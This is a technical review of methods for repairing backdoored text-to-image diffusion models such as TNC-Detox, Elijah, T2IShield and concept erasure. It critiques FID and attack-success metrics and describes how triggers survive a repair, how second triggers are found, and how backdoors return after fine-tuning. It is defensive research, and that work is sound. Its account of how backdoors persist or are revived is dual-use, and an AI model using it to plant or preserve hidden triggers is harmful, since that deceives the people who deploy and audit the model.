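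They also argue that training only on the abnormal steps leaves the normal ones undisturbed. This can't be strictly true, because all the steps share the same weights, so training on the abnormal steps can change the model's behavior at every step.

Training only the early steps can badly damage image quality with a different loss. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, used ESD, the negative-guidance method, to erase ordinary concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID was 15.4 when they trained on all steps, 15.2 on the last 70% and 69.7 on the first 70%. They explain that the early steps determine the image's overall structure before the concept's details appear, so erasing the concept there distorts the structure instead.

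TNC-Detox probably avoids such a collapse because its main loss trains the model towards a complete, normal image, whereas ESD only pushes it away from a concept. The decoupling loss is more like ESD, so giving it a much larger weight at early steps might be risky.

### Results on SDXL

SDXL is a larger successor to the first versions of Stable Diffusion. Bingzheng Wang and colleagues repaired backdoored SDXL models with the same settings and still used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the reference.

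| Attack and trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean FID before | Clean FID after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, invisible character | 1.000 | 0.000 | 58.50 | 64.85 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 1.000 | 0.000 | 63.64 | 65.18 |
| EvilEdit | 0.651 | 0.055 | 58.84 | 62.28 |
| DreamBooth backdoor | 0.986 | 0.025 | 60.98 | 61.04 |

TNC-Detox worked about as well on the larger model as on the smaller one. Clean FID rose for all four attacks, by between 0.1% and 11%, and the average rose from 60.49 to 63.34. The DreamBooth backdoor didn't show the large improvement it had on the smaller model. The test didn't include UCE or ReFACT, so it doesn't show whether TNC-Detox is still the best of the three.

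### Why not simply use the reference model?

TNC-Detox needs a trustworthy reference model that can draw what the user asked for. Someone who has such a model could use it instead of the backdoored one, but would lose any fine-tuning done on the backdoored one. Bingzheng Wang and colleagues describe, for example, a company that downloads a backdoored model, fine-tunes it on private data and puts it into service before anyone finds the backdoor. The repair needs only the reference model's images, not its weights, so the company could use a reference model it can't run itself.

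This is a good answer in principle, but the main experiments don't test it. They repair backdoored copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 using the original as the reference, when downloading the original would be quicker and would restore the model perfectly. The SDXL test is more realistic because the reference is an older, smaller model that the owner would not want to switch to. But even in that test, the model had not been fine-tuned on private data that the repair might erase.

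FID also favours TNC-Detox because the same model serves as the reference for both its training and FID. The bias is strongest for triggered FID, which measures how closely a method's new images for triggered prompts resemble the reference model's. TNC-Detox trains on the reference model's images for such prompts, while ReFACT and UCE don't. The ASR comes from separate classifiers, so it doesn't share this bias.

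The clearest sign of bias in clean FID comes from the DreamBooth backdoor. All three versions of the repair that trained on reference images improved the score from 54.80 to between 35.11 and 39.35, even though two of them left an ASR of 0.238 or more. ReFACT, which doesn't use reference images, left the score at 54.75. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from making the model more like Stable Diffusion 1.4, not from removing the backdoor.

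When the original model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, becoming more like it again is a real benefit. But if a company had taught the model to draw its own products, the same score could improve as the model forgot them. For SDXL, the score could improve as the model became more like a weaker one. This bias can't explain why clean FID increased, because TNC-Detox moved three of the four Stable Diffusion 1.4 models and all four SDXL models further from the reference on clean prompts, despite training on the reference's images.

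Scoring the repaired models against real photographs would remove this bias from the comparison with UCE and ReFACT. Testing the answer to the objection would require fine-tuning a backdoored model on a private subject, repairing it with a reference model that was never trained on that subject, and checking whether the repaired model can still generate it.

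## What the image-quality scores show and miss

The papers that introduced Elijah, TNC-Detox and SKD-CAG all report that repair largely preserved image quality, but they measured it in different ways.

| Repair | Score | Images | Standard of comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elijah | Relative change in clean FID | 2,048 | The backdoored model's own FID | +3% on average |
| TNC-Detox | Clean FID in points | 500 | Images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 42.89 to 42.40 on average |
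| SKD-CAG (Gaussian noise) | CLIP-IQA, where higher is better | 100 | None | 0.6496 to 0.6891, patch backdoor |

These results can't be converted to a common scale. An and colleagues tabulate only relative changes in FID, and a 3% rise is 0.4 points for a model that starts at 13.5 but 1.7 points for one that starts at 58. TNC-Detox's score is in points, but it measures distance from Stable Diffusion 1.4's images, so it would penalise a repaired model for producing better ones. CLIP-IQA rates each image separately, so it can't detect a loss of variety across a set.

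Each score also lacks a baseline. *Backdoor Sentinel* doesn't report how the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores against a second set of its own images. With 500 images, that score would be well above zero, so the small sample probably accounts for some of the 42.40. *Sealing The Backdoor* describes a comparison with the model before the attack, but its table omits that model, so readers can't tell whether 0.6891 is a return to the pre-attack level.

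The CLIP-IQA scores also seem to come from the same 100 triggered prompts used to test removal. If so, their rise after repair may partly reflect the disappearance of the patch, and they don't measure image quality on ordinary prompts. The paper doesn't report how much individual scores vary. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the average of 100 would have a standard error of 0.01, more than twice the gap between SKD-CAG with Gaussian noise and the noise loss alone.

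### How the number of images affects FID

FID computed from a limited number of images tends to be too high. Even two samples from the same model differ in mean and covariance, and these random differences increase the FID. The bias shrinks as the number of images $n$ grows. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian data with $d$ features, the bias can be as large as a constant times $d^2/n$. Inception produces 2,048 features per image, so $d^2$ is about 4.2 million.

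Repair studies use far fewer images than that. The covariance of $n$ images can describe variation in at most $n-1$ directions, so Elijah's 2,048 images cover at most 2,047 of the 2,048 directions in the feature space. The 500 images in the TNC-Detox tests cover at most 499, less than a quarter. Chen and colleagues cite an artificial example in which FID consistently ranked two distributions in the wrong order even with 50,000 samples. In some of their own tests on image generators, the usual FID estimate was still noticeably too high at 300,000 images.

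An and colleagues argue that a small sample is acceptable because they compare the backdoored and repaired models using the same number of images. This helps, but Elijah's relative changes may still understate the real ones. If the true FIDs are 10 and 13, a rise of 30%, and sampling adds 10 points to both, the measured scores are 20 and 23, a rise of only 15%. *HistoFID* (2026), a study of FID for pathology images, points out that the bias also depends on the model being evaluated. Equal sample sizes therefore don't guarantee that the bias cancels.

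A correction called FID∞ removes much of the bias. The simplest version computes FID on a third of the images and again on the other two thirds, then doubles the second score and subtracts the first. This cancels the part of the bias proportional to $1/n$. One of Chen and colleagues' newer estimators was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000. They didn't test samples smaller than 10,000, so it's unclear how much these corrections would help with 2,048 images, let alone 500.

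### When a few images change a lot

Even with unlimited images, FID can hide severe damage to a small group of them. For example, suppose Inception recorded a single feature, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the repair. The repair shifts this feature by three standard deviations in 2% of images, perhaps those from prompts that mention dogs, and leaves the other 98% unchanged.

The new mean is $0.02\times 3=0.06$. The variance grows because the shifted images lie far from the rest:

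$$1+0.02\times 0.98\times 3^2=1.1764$$

The new standard deviation is therefore about 1.085. With one feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations:

$$(0.06-0)^2+(1.085-1)^2\approx 0.0036+0.0072\approx 0.011$$

FID rises by only about 0.01. Shifting every image by a tenth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice, gives almost the same score. But FID computed only on the damaged images is $3^2=9$, more than 800 times as large, so the damage is easy to find if one knows which prompts to test.

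Sampling error makes the 0.01 added by the damage harder to detect. In this example, the expected FID between the original distribution and $n$ fresh images from it is about $1.5/n$. That is 0.015 for 100 images, which is more than the damage adds, and 0.0007 for 2,048 images. Real FID uses 2,048 features and all the correlations between them, so its sampling error is much larger for the same number of images.

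### What the features leave out

FID compares only the means and covariances of Inception features, so two sets of images can match on both and still look different. *What FID Hides* (2026) describes an extreme case in which researchers started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels only to match the feature mean and covariance of real photographs. The resulting images had a lower FID than a separate set of real photographs. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee realistic images, although repaired models are unlikely to fail this badly because no repair optimises for FID in this way.

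Inception's features also lose information. The network learned to recognise objects, which requires it to disregard some differences in texture and sharpness, and it averages its features over the whole image. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that this averaging makes FID less sensitive to local flaws, and that replacing Inception with CLIP or a similar network doesn't solve the problem. FID could therefore miss damage from repairing a patch backdoor. In the benchmark of Lin and colleagues, BadT2I's patch is 128 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image and covers a sixteenth of the area, so FID might hardly change if a repair left a smudge in that corner.

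*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews evidence that FID can also mislead on images unlike those Inception was trained on, including human faces, and that it underrates diffusion models on one standard face collection. Elijah's FID changes for face models are therefore not a very reliable guide to how the images looked. For text-to-image models, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) cites findings that FID can disagree with human judgement and fail to reflect gradual improvements.

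### An independent test of Elijah and T2IShield

Lin and colleagues re-tested both repairs for their BackdoorDM benchmark in 2025, using 10,000 images for each FID score. The table below shows their results for backdoors with a fixed target image. A rise in MSE means the triggered output has moved away from the target.

| Attack | Repair | MSE before | Change in MSE | FID before | Change in FID |
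|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | Elijah | 0.020 | +0.34 | 18.21 | +0.36 |
| TrojDiff | Elijah | 0.070 | +0.04 | 19.71 | +11.65 |
| VillanDiffusion | Elijah | 0.030 | +0.13 | 13.50 | +1.53 |
| InviBackdoor | Elijah | 0.095 | 0.00 | 58.19 | −39.26 |
| VillanDiffusion, text trigger | T2IShield | 0.001 | +0.16 | 28.81 | +35.74 |

The benchmark doesn't state whether its FID changes are absolute or relative. They can't be proportions like Elijah's, because a drop greater than 1 would mean that FID fell by more than 100%, which is impossible. They could be percentages, but differences in FID points are much more likely. Subtracting 39.26 from InviBackdoor's FID of 58.19 gives 18.93, which is close to the scores of the BadDiffusion and TrojDiff models trained on the same images. The benchmark's table for object replacement also reports plain differences.

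If the changes for Elijah are read as points, they amount to rises of 2% for BadDiffusion, 11% for VillanDiffusion and 59% for TrojDiff. An and colleagues reported a rise of 4%, and only the TrojDiff result is far from that.

Longer training could explain it, because the TrojDiff repair ran for far more epochs than the BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion repairs did. The trigger may also have been harder to reconstruct, because all the noise-triggered models in the re-test had only 10% of their training data poisoned, and Truong and Le found that Elijah's inversion worked poorly at that rate. The inversion settings (100 rounds and a learning rate of 0.1) are an unlikely cause because they were the same as in the original paper.

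It is harder to judge how much of each backdoor survived. BadDiffusion's MSE rose to 0.36. Lin and colleagues measured the same value for the unrepaired model with the DDIM sampler, under which this attack fails, so the repair probably removed that backdoor completely. TrojDiff reached only 0.11 and VillanDiffusion 0.16, but these values may not be on the same scale. If one evaluation used pixel values from −1 to 1 and another from 0 to 1, the same images would differ in MSE by a factor of four. The MSE between a clean model's images and the target would show what value to expect after complete removal, but the benchmark doesn't include it. An and colleagues instead count an attack as successful if the MSE is below a threshold, so a rise from 0.07 to 0.11 could appear as complete removal or no removal, depending on the threshold.

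InviBackdoor, the attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Diffusion Models*, shows most clearly why FID alone is not a reliable measure of repair. It uses a faint trigger optimised to escape notice. Elijah left the MSE unchanged to two decimal places, yet FID improved by two thirds. The attack had badly damaged normal generation, and the extra training on clean images seems to have repaired that damage without removing the backdoor. By FID alone, this would be the most successful repair in the table. An and colleagues hadn't tested this attack, so the result extends their findings rather than contradicting them.

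T2IShield more than doubled FID, from 28.81 to 64.55. The original T2IShield experiments didn't measure clean FID, so there is no earlier figure to compare with. The trigger was "latte coffee" and the model drew faces from captions about faces, so a precise edit should hardly have affected ordinary prompts. Lin and colleagues don't name the editing method they used, but the damage is closer to what *Backdoor Sentinel* found with UCE than to what it found with ReFACT.

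Lin and colleagues also tested T2IShield on object replacement, applying it to five models whose trigger turned dogs into cats, and used GPT-4o to score the images. Accuracy is the share of details in an ordinary prompt that appear in the image. Preservation is the same measure for a triggered prompt, counting only the details unrelated to the swap. This table does not include FID.

| Attack | ASR before | Preservation before | Accuracy before | All three after T2IShield |
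|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | 96.80% | 5.50% | 83.41% | 0% |
| BadT2I | 40.30% | 82.19% | 83.94% | 0% |
| Textual inversion | 88.70% | 30.34% | 84.27% | 0% |
| DreamBooth | 51.30% | 60.22% | 70.87% | 0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.10% | 85.25% | 83.01% | 0% |

The benchmark lists only changes in scores. Each change is the negative of the score before repair, so every score fell to exactly zero. Taken at face value, these results mean the repaired models could no longer draw anything they were asked to. Judged by the ASR column alone, all five models would seem perfectly repaired.

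Lin and colleagues don't comment on the zeros. The judge seems to have worked, because a different defence that rewords prompts changed accuracy by at most 0.22 points on the four models where they tested it. Even a badly damaged model should draw an occasional person or beach by accident, so an exact zero for all five suggests blank images or a fault in the evaluation. The zeros also conflict with the original T2IShield experiments, where ReFACT restored nearly normal images after a Rickrolling the Artist attack. Until someone repeats the test, the result isn't good evidence about how T2IShield handles object replacement.

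### Measurements that would reveal hidden damage

The most useful addition would be a set of prompts close to the trigger. For "beautiful dog", these could be "a dog", "a puppy", "a beautiful horse" and "a cat". If a repair damages 2% of ordinary images, a random set of 100 prompts will produce two damaged images on average and has a 13% chance of producing none. Damaged images will make up a larger share of a set of related prompts, which makes the damage easier to see.

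Prompt-following also needs to be measured separately. A CLIP score gives one number for how well an image matches its whole caption, while Lin and colleagues' accuracy measure checks each detail in the caption. For "Three black dogs running on the beach", GPT-4o is used to check whether the image contains a dog, three dogs, three black dogs and a beach. If the image contains only one dog, the answers show that the number is wrong. GPT-4o makes mistakes, so someone should check a sample of its answers by hand.

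The benchmark's scores for the unrepaired models show why LPIPS is worth reporting alongside FID. The textual inversion backdoor had an FID of 18.44 and an LPIPS of 0.0055, so its ordinary images were almost identical to the clean model's. BadT2I had a slightly better FID of 17.95 but an LPIPS of 0.2133, so its ordinary images had changed far more. A high LPIPS doesn't prove that the new images are worse, but it is a reason to inspect them.

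Diversity is worth measuring because most repairs train on a small set of images, and TNC-Detox uses only 100 prompts. *What FID Hides* notes that FID doesn't show whether images have become too scattered or too alike. Precision and recall can separate the two cases, and *HistoFID* reports both alongside its distance. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that the model's output covers. A simpler check is to generate several images from each prompt with different starting noise and see whether they vary less than before the repair.

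Finally, an evaluation needs to test whether triggered prompts produce the right content again. The preservation rate can't show this for object replacement, because Lin and colleagues' instructions to GPT-4o leave out the original object. If a repaired model drew an empty beach for "a beautiful dog on the beach", it would have an ASR of zero and a perfect preservation rate. Asking the accuracy questions about the triggered image would reveal that the dog is missing.

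## Whether a trigger still works after repair

Researchers test most published repairs only by feeding the attacker's trigger to the repaired model and counting how often the target appears. If the target never appears, that trigger no longer works, but a different trigger might still produce the same target, and later training might bring the backdoor back. Each possibility needs its own test, because a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

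### The attacker's own trigger

Even the simplest test, counting how many triggered images show the target, can miss a working trigger. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 triggered images for each repaired model. If none of them shows the target, the true success rate is probably below 0.3%. But for a fixed-image target, they counted an attack as successful only if the mean squared error between the output and the target was below 0.001. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that allows a typical error of about 3% of the range. A faded copy of the target, or one shifted by a few pixels, would count as a failed attack even though it would be easy to recognise.

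Checking the images themselves, including those made without the trigger, is therefore useful alongside the score. After Jiang and colleagues zeroed trigger-sensitive channels, the target appeared from ordinary noise, which a test using only triggered inputs would have missed.

The starting noise can also affect the result. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) warns that a model with an erased concept can pass a test that uses one fixed seed (the number that determines the starting noise) and still generate the concept with other seeds. The paper is about unlearning, but a backdoor trigger that fails with one seed after repair could plausibly still work with others.

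Outside the laboratory, someone repairing a noise-triggered model can only check whether the reconstructed trigger still works. Because the repair trained the model on that exact input, the trigger will probably fail, which is weak evidence that the attacker's original trigger fails too.

### A second trigger for the same target

A repaired model can pass the test with the true trigger and still contain a working backdoor. An and colleagues repaired a BadDiffusion model that drew a hat when its starting noise contained a stop sign. After 20 updates without the ordinary training loss, the real stop sign no longer produced the hat, but a newly inverted trigger did.

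The weights probably still contain the attacker's hat. The "natural triggers" of clean models typically produce plain colours or noise, and the search was given no information about the target, so it is unlikely to have found the hat by chance.

Many patterns can activate the backdoor, and Jiang and colleagues call the full set a "trigger space". The repair probably trained against only one of these patterns. It generalised enough to stop the real trigger from working too, but not to the whole space. The experiment by An and colleagues shows that a mismatch between real and reconstructed triggers can be an issue when the repair is incomplete, although they write that it is not an issue for their framework.

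Someone who stops repairing the model as soon as the ASR reaches zero may therefore stop too early. In this example, the ASR had reached zero by the twentieth update, so it could no longer help decide how much more training the model needed.

An and colleagues don't report running the inversion again after their complete repair, which adds the ordinary training loss. They used the known triggers to get the near-perfect results for their 296 models, so those results don't show whether other triggers survived. The added loss gives only limited reassurance, because training on clean images alone left the original backdoor almost untouched. The complete repair may well disable more of the trigger space, but this needs a test, which on a small model would take only 100 rounds of inversion and a few generated images.

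A failed search for a trigger is weaker evidence than a successful one. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Elijah's inversion found no working trigger for several kinds of model known to contain one. Running more than one inversion method, each from several random starts, would make a negative result more convincing.

A second trigger is most dangerous when the repaired model's weights are public, because an attacker could then search for it using the same inversion as the defender. Ordinary users are very unlikely to produce it by chance.

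Repaired image classifiers have a similar weakness. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) added faint, specially computed changes to images that already carried the original trigger. This raised the ASR of repaired classifiers by an average of 66 percentage points. The same changes had little effect on clean classifiers or on images without the trigger, so they were exploiting something the repairs had left behind. Changes computed for a classifier repaired by one method also worked on classifiers repaired by other methods, with an average ASR of 32.1%.

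### Erasing the target by name

Someone who can't find the trigger could try to erase the target instead, so that no trigger could produce it. Braun and colleagues tested this on copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 in which a meaningless string of letters produced images of a particular celebrity. They erased the celebrity by name, as someone who didn't know the trigger would, then generated 250 images from prompts with the name and 250 from prompts with the trigger in its place. They also generated 25 images of each of ten other celebrities to check whether the model could still draw them. A face classifier identified the people in the images. The researchers repeated the test for ten target celebrities and ran a similar experiment with the ten object classes of CIFAR-10, such as birds and ships.

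They tested six erasure methods: ESD, UCE and the following four.

- MACE removes traces of the concept from the surrounding words, then trains small add-on weights to suppress attention to it in the parts of the image where it appears.
- RECE repeats UCE's edit several times, each time computing the embedding that still evokes the concept best and erasing that too.
- Receler inserts small "eraser" modules into the U-Net and trains them against prompts optimised to bring the concept back.
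- AdvUnlearn also trains against such prompts, but it changes the text encoder and adds a loss that preserves ordinary prompts.

Braun and colleagues tested each method on four kinds of backdoor. The table gives the highest trigger success among the four, since someone repairing a model wouldn't know which kind it had. The second and last columns come from models without a backdoor and show how well each method works in normal use.

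| Erasure method | Celebrity drawn from name | Trigger success, celebrities | Trigger success, objects | Other celebrities recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 91.8% | – | 91.6% |
| UCE | 0.4% | 82.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| ESD | 3.9% | 55.0% | 70.8% | 83.9% |
| MACE | 1.9% | 49.2% | 74.4% | 91.3% |
| RECE | 0.1% | 80.2% | 94.4% | 70.9% |
| Receler | 0.1% | 36.3% | 39.1% | 67.4% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 57.1% | 82.8% | 91.7% |

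Every method made the name almost useless for generating the celebrity, but none reliably disabled the trigger. Random guessing would score 10% for objects, because the classifier has ten classes, and close to zero for celebrities, because it covers 2,300 faces.

Receler resisted the backdoors best but damaged the model most. After Receler, the model drew recognisable versions of other celebrities only 67.4% of the time, compared with 91.6% for the original model. AdvUnlearn caused no such drop but left more triggers working.

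Stopping early leaves the trigger more effective, as it did with Elijah. Braun and colleagues tracked three celebrities during erasure and found that after about 30 iterations of Receler, the target's name no longer worked but the most persistent backdoor still worked about half the time. Further training weakened the trigger but lowered recognition of other celebrities to below 80%. Stopping RECE or AdvUnlearn once the name no longer worked would also have left a stronger backdoor than the final results suggest.

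How the trigger reaches the target helps explain the results. A backdoor in the text encoder gives the trigger nearly the same embedding as the target's name, so the trigger fails once the U-Net no longer produces anything recognisable from that embedding. The five methods that change the U-Net reduced these backdoors to less than 10% for celebrities and to about chance for objects. AdvUnlearn, which does not change the U-Net, reduced them only to 44% for celebrities and 83% for objects.

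A backdoor in the U-Net can connect the trigger to the picture without involving the target's name. Erasure changes how the model responds to that name and, in the more robust methods, to other inputs that a search finds. If the search misses the trigger, the connection may survive, so testing the model with the target's name doesn't show whether the trigger still works.

These experiments don't rule out a repair aimed at the trigger itself. T2IShield distinguished triggered prompts from clean ones fairly well in the celebrity models, with an AUC of about 90% (50% would be guessing), so a repairer might be able to find the trigger and neutralise it. Erasing the target makes sense mainly when nobody should be able to generate it, and even then only as an additional safeguard.

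A repair that disables one trigger may also leave others in the same model working. Braun and colleagues tested MACE on a model with five trigger-target pairs. It reduced one trigger's success rate from 87.6% to 0.4% but was less effective against another.

The problem also occurs in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the most persistent backdoor still produced the erased celebrity 71% to 91% of the time after erasure with ESD, UCE or RECE. The other three methods didn't work on that version even without a backdoor.

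Braun and colleagues also ran a smaller test on FLUX.1, a newer model that uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. They erased nudity and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found in images from 931 prompts. After erasure with ESD, the count was 275 for a clean model and 761 for the worst of three backdoored ones. With UCE, the counts were 245 and 702. The backdoor in the text encoder hardly changed the count, as expected from the celebrity results. These counts aren't comparable with the success rates in the table. The clean model's counts are higher than those for Stable Diffusion 1.4 (197 and 83), which suggests that erasure itself works less well on FLUX.1.

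### What further training can bring back

People often fine-tune a repaired model to teach it a new subject or style. Evidence on erased concepts suggests that this can undo earlier changes even when the new images are unrelated to the erased concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on pictures of other celebrities. They ran a similar test with three objects. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. EraseDiff is another method that erases by fine-tuning.

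| Erasure method | Celebrities, before and after fine-tuning | Objects, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4%, 95.0% | 19.2%, 99.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0%, 69.3% | 0.2%, 99.5% |
| MACE | 4.2%, 39.1% | 4.5%, 3.3% |
| UCE | 0.1%, 0.4% | 2.3%, 3.0% |

EraseDiff shows that erasure may not last even when the score right after it is zero. A little training may be enough to reverse it. In a test where MACE erased ten celebrities from a model, the model regained some ability to draw them after 20 fine-tuning steps on 250 images.

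Suriyakumar and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified, linear model of denoising. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the directions in which the erased concept lies, and $\mathcal{S}$ the directions in which the new images push the weights. If $G$ is the gradient during fine-tuning, the part of it that falls within $\mathcal{C}$ satisfies

$$\|P_{\mathcal{C}}G\|_F\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{C})}$$

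where $P_{\mathcal{C}}$ projects onto $\mathcal{C}$ and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{C}$. When the two overlap, training on new images also changes the weights that the erasure had cleared.

They conclude that any overlap makes some return inevitable, but the bound doesn't prove this. They define $\gamma$ as the smallest eigenvalue of $P_{\mathcal{S}}P_{\mathcal{C}}P_{\mathcal{S}}$, which is zero if even one direction in $\mathcal{S}$ is orthogonal to $\mathcal{C}$. The bound then allows a zero gradient even if other directions overlap. Real networks also aren't linear. The general idea that overlap leads to some return still fits the experiments, where the new images were of the same kind as the erased ones.

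UCE held up best in these tests, although it was among the worst at disabling planted triggers. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that its direct edit of the cross-attention weights is harder for later training to reverse than changes made by fine-tuning. If so, T2IShield's edits might also be fairly durable, but only for the triggers they disable.

UCE was much less durable when the new training images showed the erased concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) erased Van Gogh's style and then trained a small set of added weights on images in that style. After 100 steps, the style returned in most images from models treated with UCE, ESD or ConceptPrune, while AdvUnlearn's erasure rate fell only from 92% to 72.5%. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also found that objects erased with ESD or UCE returned after light fine-tuning.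 *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) reversed the erasure from several fine-tuning-based methods and proposed a method that better resists reversal.

Such tests are harder to interpret, because a model never trained on Van Gogh might also learn the style from 100 images. Work on language models shows why a clean control is necessary. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) repaired small add-on modules containing a backdoor, then trained them on five poisoned examples. With most repair methods, the ASR rose from 0% to 92–100% after one epoch. A clean model stayed at 0% after the first epoch but reached 100% after the second. The rise after one epoch therefore shows that a trace of the old backdoor remained, but a high ASR after two epochs does not, because five examples are enough by then to plant a new backdoor.

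Min and colleagues included clean controls in their tests of image classifiers. They trained repaired classifiers for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. Classifiers repaired by adversarial neuron pruning returned to an attack success rate (ASR) of about 82% on average, and those repaired by a leading fine-tuning method returned to about 85%, while the ASR of clean classifiers stayed low. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar result in models that process images and text, where 50 poisoned samples were enough to restore a high ASR after several repairs.

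Fast relearning matters mainly as a sign that the repair left part of the old backdoor in the weights, where harmless training or a different trigger might also reactivate it. It adds little threat in itself, because someone who can add poisoned examples to the training data could plant a new backdoor anyway.

In the classifier study, one repair did last. Min and colleagues fine-tuned on images with the exact trigger and correct labels, and in one typical setting the ASR was 1.3% after the repair and 2.2% after the retraining. When a repair used reconstructed triggers instead, the backdoor returned. They then developed a training method that also uses reconstructed triggers but moves the weights further from the backdoored model. With this method, the ASR after retraining was 4.6% in the same setting. If diffusion models behave similarly, repairs that start from an exactly known text trigger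 should last longer than those that depend on a reconstructed noise trigger.

Nobody appears to have tested whether fine-tuning a repaired diffusion model brings its backdoor back. Min and colleagues leave diffusion models to future work, and the papers on Elijah and Diff-Cleanse report no fine-tuning after repair. The closest evidence comes from a failed version of Diff-Cleanse. When training on clean images updated the channels it had zeroed, the backdoor often returned. This shows that harmless training can revive a backdoor after an incomplete repair, but not how often it does so after a good one.

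### A procedure for checking a repair

These findings support a longer check than a single ASR measurement:

1. Before the repair, save a copy of the backdoored model and some examples of its target. If possible, obtain a clean model of the same type as a control.
2. Test every known or reconstructed trigger on the repaired model with about 1,000 different starting noises, using a sampler with which the trigger worked before. Compare the results with the clean model's and look at the images for altered copies of the target. Generate images without the trigger as well.
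3. Search the repaired model for new triggers. For a noise trigger, run at least two inversion methods from several random starts. For a text trigger, screen a fresh set of prompts and try parts and rewordings of the known phrase. Don't rely on the target's name as a substitute for the trigger.
4. If the search finds a trigger that works, add it to the repair data, repair the model again and return to step 2.
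5. Fine-tune a copy of the repaired model on clean images like those its owner expects to use later. Repeat the trigger tests after about 20 steps, after 100 and at the end, and run the search for new triggers once more on the result.
6. If a clean control is available, train copies of it and of the repaired model on the same few triggered examples. Compare them after every epoch. If the repaired model relearns the backdoor much sooner, part of it probably remains.
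7. Repeat the image-quality tests on the final version, since each extra round of repair can do further damage.

The relearning comparison is the easiest step to leave out, because it requires a clean model and its result is harder to interpret. Fine-tuning on clean images matters if the owner plans to develop the model further. The search for new triggers matters most when the repaired weights will be public, because an attacker can then run the same search.
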